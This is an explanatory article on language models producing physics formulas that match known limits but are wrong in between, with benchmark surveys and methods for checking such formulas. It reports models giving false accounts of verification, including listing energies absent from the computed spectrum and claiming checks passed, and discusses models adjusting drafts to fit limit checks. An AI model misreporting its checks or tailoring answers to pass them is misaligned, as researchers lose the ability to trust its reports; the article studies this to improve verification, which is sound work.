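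The model also gave false reports of this test. When Pozsgay and Vona told it to compare its energies with exact diagonalization, it wrote and ran suitable programs, but sometimes then listed energies that weren't in the spectrum. They saw this only when the Bethe equations were wrong and correct energies would have exposed the error. From then on, they used a separate program for the diagonalization. For the published examples, the model also worked in separate sessions, without access to the chain's energy formula, when it wrote the programs that solve the Bethe equations. It therefore could not compute the right energies and adjust its own to match.

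### Mistakes the experts did not list

Neither project measured how often such errors occur. Schwartz describes selected mistakes from a long series, in an article published by the company that makes the model, and Pozsgay and Vona list types of mistakes without counting them. The researchers chose problems for which they knew the methods and the checks. The results also depended heavily on the model, and the free versions of ChatGPT made no useful progress on the third chain. Newer models have since replaced all of those used here, so even an exact count would be a poor guide to current ones. The projects do show that a capable model can make these mistakes in real research and report a check as passed when it wasn't.

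The experts may also have missed some errors. In the version of Schwartz's paper dated 7 January 2026, the coefficient of ln²c in the expansion of R is twice as large in the main text as in the appendix. Putting the main text's version into the formula for the distribution would double the leading logarithm. The next equation nevertheless has the correct coefficient, which agrees with a 1997 calculation and with the simulation. Pozsgay and Vona also found in their project that intermediate formulas were sometimes wrong although the final ones were right. Checking the limits of the final formula cannot reveal such a mistake, but a reader who uses the intermediate formula in another calculation will carry the mistake over.

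## How often do language models produce such formulas?

Nobody seems to have measured this directly. Researchers have counted models' wrong answers to physics problems and sorted them by cause, but not by whether a wrong formula has the right limits. The closest experiment, on atmospheric science problems, measured how often models use a familiar formula outside the range where it holds.

### Defining the rate

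The rate is the share of a model's wrong formulas that have the correct leading term in every standard limit of the problem. It is separate from the model's error rate, because even if a model is seldom wrong, most of its wrong formulas can still match the limits in this way.

Suppose a model writes 100 formulas and 20 are wrong. A physicist checks the limits of all 100 and catches 15 of the wrong ones. The other 5 match every limit, so 25 percent of the wrong formulas pass the check. She keeps 85 formulas, including those 5, so the check cuts the share of wrong formulas from 20 percent to about 6 percent. Checking the same limits again won't find the remaining 5.

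In general, if a share w of all formulas is wrong and the rate is r, the share of wrong formulas among those that pass is

wr/(1 − w + wr).

With w = 0.2 and r = 0.8, 17 percent of the formulas that pass would be wrong. The limit check would hardly improve on the original 20 percent, so judging how far to trust a pass requires at least a rough value for r.

### When the model has already checked the limits

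A model in thinking mode can also check limits before anyone sees its answer. If it discards the 15 drafts that fail, the physicist receives 85 formulas, 5 of them wrong, and her own limit check catches none of the 5. Repeating the check therefore adds almost no evidence that a formula is right. It does confirm that the model made the check, which is worth knowing after the false reports in Schwartz's project and in Pozsgay and Vona's.

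If the model instead adjusts the failing drafts until their limits come out right, without finding the mistake in the derivation, all 20 wrong formulas could reach the physicist with correct limits.

| What the model does with its 15 failing drafts | Formulas the physicist receives | Wrong ones before her check | Wrong ones after her check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves them in | 100 | 20 | 5 of 85 (6%) |
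| Discards them | 85 | 5 | 5 of 85 (6%) |
| Adjusts them to fit the limits | 100 | 20 | 20 of 100 (20%) |

The last row is the extreme case, since some adjustments would produce the correct formula by chance. Researchers take this kind of behaviour seriously. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) includes a prompt that forbids models from guessing a formula's form and fitting its constants, or from guessing an answer and only checking that it satisfies the conditions.

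Software can also filter a model's drafts. *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics* (2025) describes a verifier that uses an algebra program to score candidate solutions. In one case, recomputing the integrals showed that the candidate's average was wrong by a factor of σ, the width of the distribution. Because this kind of filter removes the errors it can detect, undetectable errors make up a larger share of those that remain.

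The rate can therefore rise as models improve. If a newer model avoids 14 of the 15 errors that spoil a limit, but only 2 of the 5 that don't, it makes 4 errors, 3 of which match the limits. The rate rises from 25 to 75 percent, even though the number of limit-matching errors falls from 5 to 3.

### The atmospheric-physics experiment

Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Regime Changes Expose Formula Misuse in Large Language Models*, collected 72 physical mechanisms from atmospheric science and neighbouring fields. Each has a standard formula that holds only under certain conditions. One of them is the warming effect of extra carbon dioxide, which climate scientists express as a forcing, in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. If x is the fractional increase in concentration from 280 parts per million, the two formulas are

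standard: 5.35x

correct: 5.35 ln(1 + x)

The standard formula is the leading term of the correct one for small x. It is only 0.5 percent too high for a 1 percent increase in carbon dioxide, but 44 percent too high for a doubling (x = 1), where it gives 5.35 instead of 3.71.

The researchers wrote four versions of each problem. In the "inside" version the standard formula is accurate to within 2 percent, and in the "outside" version it is off by at least 15 percent. The other two versions add one sentence to the outside version, either a warning that the standard treatment fails or a statement of the correct formula. With 20 sets of numbers for each mechanism, there were 5,760 problems. The model had to write a short program to compute the answer, which counted as right if it was within 5 percent of the correct value.

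Ran and colleagues tested 16 configurations of open models on the problems. Each configuration is one model with thinking mode either on or off.

| Version | Accuracy across the 16 configurations |
|---|---|
| Inside | The baseline for each configuration |
| Outside | 13 to 57 percentage points below the baseline |
| Outside, with a warning | 0.7 to 8.4 points better than without it |
| Outside, with the correct formula | From 8 points below the baseline to 14 points above it |

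The last row shows that the models could do the calculation once they had the right formula. Without it, they often used the standard one. Depending on the configuration, 32 to 69 percent of the wrong outside answers were within 2 percent of the standard formula's value.

DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much larger model tested with thinking off, did about as badly as the better open configurations. Its accuracy fell by 28 points outside the standard range, and 46 percent of its wrong answers there matched the standard formula. In another test, it also had to state whether the standard formula was valid for the problem. It answered no for 32 percent of problems outside the range and 6 percent of those inside it, so its judgement was somewhat informative. But it often used the formula even after judging it invalid. In those cases, 53 percent of its wrong answers matched the formula, compared with 52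 percent when it had judged the formula valid.

In a further test on 17 of the mechanisms, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 23 percent of the outside problems unaided, 54 percent with a handbook of 60 formulas that included the right one, and 97 percent with only the right formula. This suggests that knowing a formula fails doesn't help much if the model can't produce the replacement. Ran and colleagues say they can't tell whether the model never learned the missing formula or just failed to recall it.

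Strong models did much better with thinking on. Ran and colleagues tested two of them on a separate set of 46 textbook problems, which they had kept out of their own models' training. Each problem had one condition changed so that the original method no longer applied. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 97 percent with thinking on and 57 percent with it off, while GPT-5.5 solved 99 and 78 percent. Thinking helped less reliably in the smaller models, and for three of them it widened the gap between inside and outside problems. The researchers did not run either strong model on the 72-mechanism test with thinking on, so the scores of 97 and 99 percent apply only to the textbook problems.

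The best models get no more than about 3 percent of problems like those wrong, so limit-matching errors must be at least that rare. This bound doesn't carry over to long research calculations, where models fail more often.

### Why this is a different error

A model that uses the small-x formula for a doubling of carbon dioxide is applying one limit outside the range where it holds. This is different from a limit-matching error, where the formula is right in both limits. The speed at which a small particle settles through air, another of the 72 mechanisms, gives a numerical example of the difference.

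The standard formula, Stokes' law, treats air as a continuous fluid. A particle about as small as the mean free path of the air molecules falls faster than this. Let y be the mean free path divided by the particle's radius. A common version of the correction, named after Ebenezer Cunningham, multiplies the Stokes speed by

1 + y(1.257 + 0.4e^(−1.1/y)).

When y is small, this factor is close to 1, and when y is large, it is close to 1.657y. In an example that Ran and colleagues give, Stokes' law predicts 4.16 micrometres per second and the correct speed is 7.16, which corresponds to y ≈ 0.55. Someone who remembered only the two limits might add them:

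| Factor | Limit of small y | Limit of large y | Speed in the example (micrometres per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Stokes' law) | Correct | Wrong | 4.16 (42% too low) |
| 1 + 1.657y (sum of the limits) | Correct | Correct | 7.95 (11% too high) |
| Cunningham's correction | Correct | Correct | 7.16 |

The first two answers would both count as wrong in the experiment, but only the first would count as a match with the standard formula. The sum of the limits would be among the remaining 31 to 68 percent of wrong answers, along with sign errors, wrong units and all other mistakes.

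This gives a rough ceiling for the rate in these models. Where a mechanism has a known limit on the far side, as the settling particle does, an answer from the standard formula fails the check there. If all 72 mechanisms had such a limit, at most 31 to 68 percent of the wrong outside answers could match every limit. But some don't. In one problem, a weather radar shows a wind speed of 21 metres per second as −7.88 because the speed is beyond the range it can display, and no second limit is involved. Even if the ceiling held, the actual rate could be anywhere below it.

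The experiment makes the reconstruction hypothesis more plausible, because it shows that models can often produce a limiting formula but not the one that holds beyond that limit. A model can then apply the limiting formula outside its range, as these models often did, or construct a formula that matches both limits. Nobody has counted how often models construct such a formula.

Ran and colleagues found an effect resembling selection when they trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding it for correct answers. The share of its wrong outside answers that matched the standard formula rose from 30 to 75 percent, and the typical error fell from 89 to 46 percent of the correct value. The model got a different set of mechanisms wrong after training, so the comparison doesn't show that any particular mistake changed. But the remaining errors were more uniform and closer to the truth, which makes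 them harder to notice.

### Error counts from research problems

Benchmarks built from recent papers give a broader picture of what goes wrong, though a less precise one. Miao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *PRL-BENCH*, turned 100 theoretical and computational papers from the journal *Physical Review Letters* into research tasks. Six models attempted each task five times, with access to a program for running code. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 44 out of 100. Another model, GPT-5, did the grading and gave each failed subtask one of four labels:

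| Label | What it covers | Typical share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Formulaic or conceptual | An unsuitable theory or formula, or wrong boundary conditions | 45–55% |
| Calculation | Mistakes in algebra or arithmetic | 20–30% |
| Derivation | Invalid steps, invented formulas or unjustified assumptions | 8–13% |
| Incomplete | Missing or partial answers | Most of the rest |

Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, with 64 percent of its errors in the last category.

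The large share of formulaic errors suggests that models often start from the wrong formula, but the label doesn't show whether that formula had the right limits. Suppose a task asks for the rate of escape over a barrier. One model uses Kramers' weak-friction formula for every strength of friction, and another interpolates by adding the reciprocals of his weak- and strong-friction rates. Both answers could get the same label because both use an unsuitable formula, but the first is wrong in the strong-friction limit and the second is right in both limits.

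Limit-matching errors could also be counted under the other labels. A wrong subleading coefficient may come from a slip in the algebra, which counts as a calculation error. An unjustified assumption about the formula's form counts as a derivation error. Many subtasks also require only a number, such as the energy of a particular lattice at a particular coupling, so there is no formula to check against known limits. *PhysElite* (2026), which tests models on olympiad problems, has a closer category, physical-law errors. But that category combines choosing the wrong principle with applying a law outside its valid conditions, and neither is the same as matching both limits with a formula that is wrong in between.

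In a newer benchmark, *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed a condition in published theoretical work and asked five models to derive the consequences, with and without tools for algebra and literature search. Across 209 pairs of answers, calculation errors fell from 123 without tools to 67 with them. Conceptual errors rose from 70 to 75, and their share of all errors rose from 24 to 36 percent. The two settings also differed in how much reasoning the models could do, so the tools may not be the only cause. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if the tools helped catch wrong arithmetic but not wrong assumptions.

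Some errors that strong models make on hard problems would fail a limit check. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines 45 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol answered correctly at most once in four attempts. In all four attempts at one question, the model accepted the claim that a certain system is superconducting. The question allowed the limit in which electrons can't hop between sites, and in that limit the system can't be a superconductor. On other questions, the model used a correct result where its conditions didn't hold, or had all the correct components but reported a different quantity from the one requested. These cases are too few and too varied to estimate what share of the model's errors would pass every limit check.

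### Measuring the rate from stored answers

Researchers could measure the rate without running any new models, because many benchmarks already have large collections of wrong answers. A suitable procedure would be:

1. Select problems whose answer is a formula with a free dimensionless parameter, and have physicists confirm the reference formula.
2. List the standard limits of each problem, with the leading term in each, before anyone looks at the models' answers.
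3. Divide each wrong formula by the correct one and follow the ratio towards each limit. The formula passes if the ratio goes to 1 in all of them.
4. Divide the number of wrong formulas that pass by the total number of wrong formulas.

Ansari and colleagues had physicists review 308 apparent model errors on six benchmarks, and only 19 were genuine. In 194 cases the question or the reference answer was defective, and in 95 the grader had rejected a correct answer. For example, one automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written in the equivalent form √6P/18. The audit concentrated on questions that a strong model seemed to fail, so defects were probably more common among them than in the benchmarks as a whole.

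Without a review of this kind, the measured rate could be far too high. If a grader rejected a correct answer, anyone who compared only the limits would mistake it for a limit-matching error. Comparing the formulas between the limits as well removes these cases, because the ratio of the answer to the reference formula is 1 everywhere. A faulty reference formula is harder to detect. If it has the right limits and is wrong in between, a model that gives the correct formula will appear to have made the error, and only a physicist who rederives the answer will notice.

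The standard limits have to be chosen first, before anyone sees the answers, because the rate depends on them. Adding a limit can only lower the rate or leave it unchanged, so someone who had seen the answers could push the rate up or down by dropping or adding limits. In the third step, checking the limits algebraically is safer than checking them numerically. The correlation energy of the electron gas still differs from its low-density limit by 10 percent at r_s = 900, so a numerical check that stops at too small an r_s can reject a formula whose leading term is correct.

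The stored answers also need to be in a form that researchers can evaluate at many points, such as the code functions in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026). The model in that project converts its formula into a function, and a verifier runs the function on test cases that cover the physically meaningful range of inputs. The project graded about 140,000 such attempts in validation alone. To estimate how often models produce these formulas, researchers could add test cases very close to each limit, then look for functions that pass all of them but fail in between. They would then need algebra only for this smaller group.

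The programs from the atmospheric experiment would also work for mechanisms with a known limit on each side. Ran and colleagues have already rerun some programs with different inputs. Of those that had correctly answered problems Qwen3-8B rarely solved, only about half were still correct. The others had produced the right number by coincidence. A benchmark that tests one set of inputs will therefore count some wrong formulas as right, and the total in the fourth step will omit them.

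A language model that judged the formulas by reading them would be less reliable. In *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025), GPT-4o gave the top grade to 1,070 solutions, and 190 of them, or 18 percent, failed an automatic check of the final answer. Later models are probably better graders, but a wrong formula with the right limits looks plausible.

The benchmark also has to be hard enough to produce many wrong answers. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 98.7 percent on *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain*, or one wrong answer out of 75. The two strong models with thinking on together made about six errors in 276 attempts at Ran and colleagues' textbook problems. Even if none of those six had matched the limits, the true share of wrong formulas that do could still be almost 40 percent. With 200 independent wrong formulas and a measured share of 25 percent, the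 uncertainty would shrink to about 6 percentage points either way.

Several attempts at the same problem aren't independent, because models tend to fail on the same problems. In the atmospheric experiment, the choice of mechanism accounted for 44 percent of the variation in outside accuracy, and every open configuration failed on the same seven mechanisms. The 200 wrong formulas should therefore come from many different problems, and researchers should report the rate separately for each type of problem and each model.

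If the models' working is available, researchers could also apply the procedure to the drafts. Suppose that 25 percent of the wrong first drafts match the limits, but 80 percent of the wrong final answers do. The model's own checks would then have removed most of the errors that a reader's limit check could find. Researchers could also compare each failed draft with its replacement to see whether the model derived its answer again or only adjusted it. A new derivation should often correct the values between the limits as well, while an adjustment may correct only the limits.

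## Which further checks expose the error?

If a model has already checked the limits of its formula, a reader learns almost nothing by repeating those checks and needs a different kind. Some other checks take a minute and use only the final formula, while others amount to solving the problem again. The table shows seven of them, in rough order of effort, for the oscillator decoy (1 + 1/x)e^(−x) and the correct formula n(x) = 1/(e^x − 1).

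| Check | Correct formula | Decoy | Does it expose the decoy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds at x = 1 | Between 0.368 and 1 | 0.736 | No |
| n(x) + n(−x), at x = 2 | −1 | 3.90 | Yes |
| n + n² and −dn/dx, at x = 1 | 0.921 and 0.921 | 1.277 and 1.104 | Yes |
| Peak of x³n(x) | x = 2.82 | x = 2.73 | Barely |
| Integral of x³n(x) | π⁴/15 = 6.49 | 8 | Yes |
| Constant term at small x | −1/2 | 0 | Yes |
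| Value at x = 1 | 0.582 | 0.736 | Yes |

### Bounds and symmetries

A bound is easy to check but often weak. Without its zero-point energy, a quantum oscillator always has less energy on average than a classical one at the same temperature, so n(x) is smaller than 1/x. It is also larger than e^(−x), the first term of the sum e^(−x) + e^(−2x) + … At x = 1 these bounds allow anything from 0.368 to 1, so they don't rule out the decoy's value of 0.736. A bound did rule out the simplest formula for the rate of escape over a barrier, which exceeded the upper limit, the transition-state rate, by a factor of four. But the improved version satisfies that bound and is still up to 21 percent too high.

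Symmetries are usually more informative. The energy of an oscillator depends on its frequency ν only through ν², so replacing ν with −ν can't change anything physical. Including the zero-point energy hν/2, the average energy is hν(n + 1/2). If this stays the same when ν and x change sign, n + 1/2 has to change sign as well, which means that

n(x) + n(−x) = −1.

The decoy gives 3.90 at x = 2. This check misses any error that changes sign when x does. For example, adding 0.3xe^(−x²) to the correct formula preserves both limits and the identity but makes the result 19 percent too high at x = 1.

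A similar check rules out the decoy for adding speeds, w = u + v − uv. If a spaceship moves away from Earth at speed u and fires a probe backwards at the same speed relative to the ship, the probe should be at rest relative to Earth. Setting v = −u in the decoy gives u² instead of zero, which is a quarter of the speed of light when u = 0.5.

A formula can pass this check as well and still be wrong. Suppose someone adds u/√(1 − u²) and v/√(1 − v²), the momenta per unit mass, and converts the total back into a speed. This rule is correct for everyday speeds and for light, gives zero for opposite speeds, and doesn't depend on the order of combining three speeds. But for u = v = 0.5 it gives 0.756, and the correct answer is 0.800.

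Measuring the speed of light in flowing water can distinguish these formulas. Light travels through still water at about u = 0.75 of its speed in empty space. If the water flows slowly in the same direction, the light gains only a fraction of the water's speed. The correct formula predicts a fraction of 1 − u² = 0.44, the momentum rule predicts 0.29, and the decoy predicts 0.25. In 1886, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley measured 0.434, with a possible error of 0.02.

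### Putting the formula back into its equation

Many formulas are proposed as solutions to an equation that is much easier to write down than to solve. Anyone can test such a formula by substituting it into the equation, without knowing the correct solution.

Take the falling beach ball with drag proportional to its speed. If we measure time in units of m/b and speed in units of mg/b, Newton's second law becomes

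dv/dt = 1 − v.

The ball's speed is v = t at early times and v = 1 at late times. Adding the reciprocals of these limits to get 1/v gives v = t/(1 + t), which is right in both. But the equation of motion requires the ball's acceleration to equal 1 − v. The formula's derivative is 1/(1 + t)², while 1 − v is 1/(1 + t). At t = 1 these are 1/4 and 1/2, so the formula is wrong.

For the oscillator, the variance of the number of quanta is n + n², where n is the average number. Differentiating n with respect to x shows that the variance also equals −dn/dx. The decoy formula gives different values for these two expressions.

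Substitution does not reveal a wrong starting condition. The ball's equation holds for v = 1 − Ae^(−t) with any constant A, and A must be 1 only because the ball starts from rest. A limit check at t = 0 reveals this mistake, so the two checks work well together. Neither reveals a mistake in the equation itself. The drag on a real beach ball is closer to proportional to the square of its speed, but a correct solution of an equation that makes drag proportional to speed still passes both checks.

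### Extra terms, totals and peaks

After the leading term in a limit, the next term is a natural one to check. For the oscillator, symmetry determines this term. Since n + 1/2 changes sign with x, its expansion can't contain a constant, so the constant term of n must be −1/2, whereas the decoy's is 0.

Exposing the error usually requires calculating the next term, which is easy to get wrong. In a test from *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)*, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini had to find the leading real term of an expression for small k. The real terms in k² cancel, which leaves (793/180)a⁴k⁴. In most attempts, the models treated the leading real term as proportional to k² and didn't expand the exponential far enough. Models could write code that got the right answer when prompted to use SymPy, a computer algebra program. Even a correctly calculated next term can't reveal an error that first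 appears in a later term.

A total taken over the whole range includes the errors between the limits. The total radiation from a hot black surface is proportional to the integral of x³n(x). For the decoy, this is the integral of (x³ + x²)e^(−x), which is 6 + 2 = 8, or 23 percent too high. The constant in the Stefan-Boltzmann law, which relates total radiation to temperature, would be 6.99 × 10⁻⁸ instead of the measured 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power.

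However, errors of opposite sign can cancel in an integral. Subtracting 2.008xe^(−2x) from the decoy keeps the leading terms at both ends the same and lowers the integral to the correct value, 6.49. But the new formula is 20 percent too low at x = 1 and 12 percent too high at x = 5.

The position of the spectral peak is a poor test. The decoy's spectrum peaks where x² − 2x − 2 = 0, at x = 1 + √3 = 2.73, only 3 percent below the correct 2.82. The two peaks are close because the decoy's error is nearly constant in this region, at a little under 30 percent, and multiplying a curve by a constant doesn't move its peak. The decoy's peak is 28 percent too high, so measuring the brightness there as well as the frequency would expose the error.

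### One value from the middle

A single reliable value between the limits is usually the strongest check for the effort it takes. At x = 1, the probability of holding j quanta is proportional to e^(−j). Averaging j over the levels from 0 to 10 with these probabilities gives 0.582, which rules out the decoy's 0.736 and takes a minute with a calculator.

Checking a single value can expose the error because of the identity theorem. A function is analytic on an interval if it equals a power series around every point of the interval. The theorem is that if two such functions agree at infinitely many points that pile up somewhere inside the interval, they are equal on the whole interval.

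To see why, let D be the difference between the two functions, and suppose that D is zero at a point a. If the power series of D around a has any nonzero coefficients, let its first nonzero term be c(x − a)^m. Very close to a, this term is much larger than all the later ones combined, so D has no other zero there. If every coefficient is zero, then D is zero all around a, and we can repeat the argument from a nearby point until we have covered the interval.

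Two different analytic formulas therefore agree only at isolated points, and an x chosen at random between 0.5 and 2 has zero chance of being one of those points. Multiplying a formula by 1 + C·exp(−x − 1/x) leaves every power in its expansions at both ends unchanged, but a check at any x in between exposes the error. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the factor isn't analytic at x = 0 or at infinity. The theorem also doesn't cover formulas made of separate pieces, such as the gluon amplitude, where a test in one region doesn't check the others.

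In practice we compare a limited number of digits, so the two values also have to differ enough for us to notice. The best place to test is near the crossover, where errors of this kind tend to be largest. Two or three points are better than one, since a wrong curve can cross the right one, as Wigner's formula for the electron gas did near r_s = 2. The test points also have to be ones that nobody used to build the formula.

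### How many points are enough?

Two different formulas in several variables can agree along whole lines. The speed-addition decoy, for example, agrees with the correct formula on all four edges of the square. For polynomials, the Schwartz-Zippel lemma limits the chance that a random test point falls where the two formulas agree. If their difference is a nonzero polynomial of total degree d, and each variable is chosen independently at random from the same N numbers, that chance is at most d/N.

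Multiplying the decoy's difference from the correct formula by 1 + uv leaves uv(1 − u)(1 − v), which has degree 4. If u and v are each chosen at random from the 101 values 0, 0.01, 0.02, ..., 1, then by the lemma a check at one pair misses the error at most 4/101, or 3.96 percent, of the time. It actually misses at 400 of the 10,201 pairs, or 3.92 percent, all of which have u or v equal to 0 or 1. Checks at two random pairs would both miss the error less than 0.2 percent of the time.

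Testing on a fixed grid can even give certainty. *SCOPE* (2026) describes a theorem-proving system that certifies algebraic steps by testing them on a grid of points, chosen from the range of the variables and a bound on the degree. In the speed example, u and v each appear to at most the second power, so three values for each are enough. If the polynomial is zero at all nine points, it is zero everywhere. With the values 0, 1/2 and 1, eight of the nine points lie on the edges, where the decoy is correct, so only the centre point exposes it.

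The test point has to be generic, meaning that it has no special property that could hide an error. Convenient numbers often have such a property. One TPBench problem asks for the bias of galaxy halos, which measures how strongly they follow the underlying matter, in a simulated map where negative densities are set to zero. In the faulty solution that *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics* examines, the integrals contain extra factors of σ, the width of the matter distribution. These factors have no effect at σ = 1, the value most people would try first. With an input bias of 1 and σ = 0.5, they change the answer from 0.97 to 0.49. A limit check works better here than setting σ = 1. When σ is very small, negative densities almost never occur, so the bias should keep its input value, but the faulty formula gives zero.

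### Finding a value to trust

Checking a formula between its limits requires a trustworthy value to compare it with, but in a new problem that region is often where nobody knows the answer.

Sometimes a formula can be checked against an exact solution at one interior point, such as a Prandtl number of 1 for heat transfer in a duct. But such points are often solvable because of a symmetry, and the same symmetry can make the error zero there. Two equal masses over a pulley balance, for example, so the wrong formula a/g = x³ correctly gives zero acceleration.

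A computer can also calculate the value directly from the starting equations, as Pozsgay and Vona did for short spin chains. This catches nearly any mistake made in deriving the formula from those equations, but not a mistake in the equations themselves. For example, if the oscillator can't hold exactly two quanta, the correct value at x = 1 is 0.449, but someone who overlooks this condition in both the derivation and the numerical sum will get 0.582 from both.

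Deriving the formula by a second route costs more, but it can test the whole range. For the oscillator, we can balance gains and losses of energy with a group of atoms. The rate at which the oscillator takes up a quantum from excited atoms is proportional to n + 1, and the rate at which it gives one to unexcited atoms is proportional to n. At temperature T there are e^(−x) excited atoms for each unexcited one, so

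n = (n + 1)e^(−x),

which gives n = 1/(e^x − 1) without any sum over levels. A second route misses mistakes that both routes share, for example when they start from the same wrong assumption or take a coefficient from the same faulty paper.

A mismatch can come from a difference in convention rather than an error in the formula. Ansari and colleagues describe a benchmark question that doesn't specify the normalization for a grid of quantum spins, and two common conventions give energies that differ by a factor of 4. Checking a second point usually identifies the cause, because the ratio between the two results is the same everywhere if only the normalization differs, but changes from point to point if the formula is right only in the limits.

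### What software can check

TPBench, a set of 57 problems from February 2025, automates the interior check. The model must write its final formula as a short program, and a grader runs this program and the physicists' solution on the same inputs. This requires a known answer, so it works for a benchmark but not for a new result.

For a case without a known answer, a program can try to check the derivation. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* reports that asking models to verify their own steps with SymPy barely helped. It fixed a few mistakes in easy problems but more often disrupted the reasoning. *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics*, also from 2025, gave the job to a separate agent:

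1. The model writes 50 solutions to a problem.
2. A program evaluates each final formula at five inputs. If several solutions give the same five values, it keeps only one of them.
3. An agent, which is also a language model, divides each remaining solution into steps. It writes and runs a SymPy script for each calculation and compares the output with what the solution has.
4. The agent gives the solution a score of 0 or 1. It repeats the check several times and averages the scores.
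5. The solution with the highest average wins. If there is a tie, the model compares the tied solutions in pairs.

The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Method | Graduate level (14 problems) | Research level (11 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt, on average | 63.3% | 29.3% |
| Model judges the 50 solutions without SymPy | 10 solved | 3 solved |
| Most common answer among the 50 | 11 solved | 4 solved |
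| SymPy agent chooses | 10 solved | 6 solved |
| At least one of the 50 is correct | 12 solved | 7 solved |

At research level, the agent solved two more problems than the majority vote and came within one of the maximum. At graduate level, it solved one fewer than the vote. There were so few problems that this is only modest evidence that checking steps beats voting. The scores are also out of date. Ansari and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 87.5 percent of its attempts at 54 research-level challenges that physicists had checked and repaired.

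The agent wrote a script for 83 percent of the steps. It could verify algebra, derivatives and standard integrals, but not general tensor calculations or advanced path integrals, and it could only partly verify approximations and limits. This last gap matters most here, because a model may rebuild a formula from its limits in a single sentence, with no calculation for SymPy to repeat.

A newer checker has the same weakness. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026) uses a program to repeat each operation in a solution and compare the units and the numerical result, but relies on a language model to assess whether the operation made sense. If a solution adds Wien's law to Rayleigh's law at x = 1, the step is 0.368 + 0.368 = 0.736. The arithmetic and the units are right, so the program would accept the step that creates the decoy.

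Formal proof would catch unjustified steps in a derivation. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (2026) argues for writing physics in a formal language, so that a computer can check every step much as it compiles a program. A model's derivation will rarely be complete enough for this at first. *Bridging Scales* (2026) describes a system that puts a placeholder at each gap and continues, giving the user a list of everything the model failed to justify. If the model simply joined two limits, that step should appear on the list. Even a complete formal proof shows only that the formula follows from the definitions and assumptions, which may not describe the physical system correctly.

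### Test points in a 2026 successor

*Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, by several of the same researchers, builds on TPBench's grader to grade thousands of machine-written problems. The new grader typically compares formulas at five inputs and accepts a difference of up to 10⁻⁶. The researchers argue that a wrong formula is very unlikely to match the reference that closely at every input, and the identity theorem supports their argument.

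The tolerance is absolute, though, so the grader can accept wrong values for very small quantities. At x = 12, the oscillator decoy is 8 percent too high, but the difference is only 5 × 10⁻⁷, so the grader would accept it. Any input below about x = 11 would still expose the error. A relative tolerance would avoid the problem.

The inputs should also be physically possible. The researchers first drew them at random, as the Schwartz-Zippel lemma suggests, but often got impossible values, so they now have a language model choose inputs within the physical range. The model might tend to choose convenient values such as 1, so it would be sensible to ask for values like 0.83 or 1.7 instead.

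Their reference solutions come from a language model too. Early on, the researchers found unclear statements or wrong solutions in fewer than 5 percent of the problems that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written. They now keep a problem only if GPT-5 independently reaches the same answer, which removed 18 to 31 percent of the problems that had passed the earlier quality checks. They use this agreement as a proxy for correctness, "assuming coincident errors are rare".

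### Models that check one another

There is good evidence from other subjects that coincident errors aren't rare. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, while random guessing would give 33 percent. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors coincided, even if different companies had built them.

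Having several models vote doesn't solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right. Averaging numerical estimates can fail too. If 15 models made independent errors, averaging their estimates would shrink the typical error by a factor of almost 4. But in one data set in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), averaging did not shrink the shared bias at all, because the models erred on the same questions in the same direction.

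Agreement between two models is weaker evidence when their errors overlap. For a rough calculation, suppose that each model is wrong on 20 percent of problems and we accept an answer only if they agree. If their errors are independent and they pick the same wrong answer a third of the time when both are wrong, about 2 percent of the accepted answers will be wrong. If half of each model's errors fall on problems that the other also gets wrong, and their wrong answers then match 60 percent of the time, that share rises to about 8 percent.

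None of these studies had models write formulas. There are far more ways to get a formula wrong than to pick a wrong option from a list, so two models should seldom write the same wrong formula by chance. But if both have learned the same two well-known limits and join them in the simplest way, they will get the same formula, and their agreement will not be evidence that it is right in between. In Schwartz's project, three models from different companies missed the same terms in a few places.

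A model that reviews another's work also needs something to compare it with. In *When Does Critique Improve AI-Assisted Theoretical Physics?* (2026), Niarchos, Papageorgakis and colleagues had one model solve textbook problems in quantum field theory and string theory while a second, which was given the correct solutions, criticized its attempts. The average score of DeepSeek-R1 70B rose from 67 to 81 out of 100, but nobody has a correct solution to give the critic when the result is new. Even with the solution, two models acting as judges disagreed widely. Of 300 attempts by Claude Haiku 4.5 at the hardest problem, one judge passed about 1 percent and the other passed 31 percent.

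A second model is more useful if it does a different job from the first. A physicist can give it only the starting equations and ask it to compute the value at, say, x = 0.83 with a program, rather than ask whether a formula looks right. It is safer to hide the formula from this model and to run the program separately, given the false reports in Pozsgay and Vona's project. The request should also name the calculation, because general warnings that a standard formula might fail did little to help the models in the atmospheric experiment.

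## How can a test problem separate right from wrong answers only between the limits?

A test problem can do this if its writer knows the exact answer in the intermediate regime and has worked out which wrong formulas a solver is likely to give. For a new research result, nobody may have a trustworthy value in that range, but the writer of a test problem can choose a system where one is available. A suitable procedure is:

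1. Choose a system whose exact answer a computer can calculate at any value of the dimensionless parameter.
2. List the limits that a solver would check, with the leading term in each.
3. Build several decoys that have the right leading term in all of these limits.
4. Divide each decoy by the exact answer and find where the ratios are furthest from 1.
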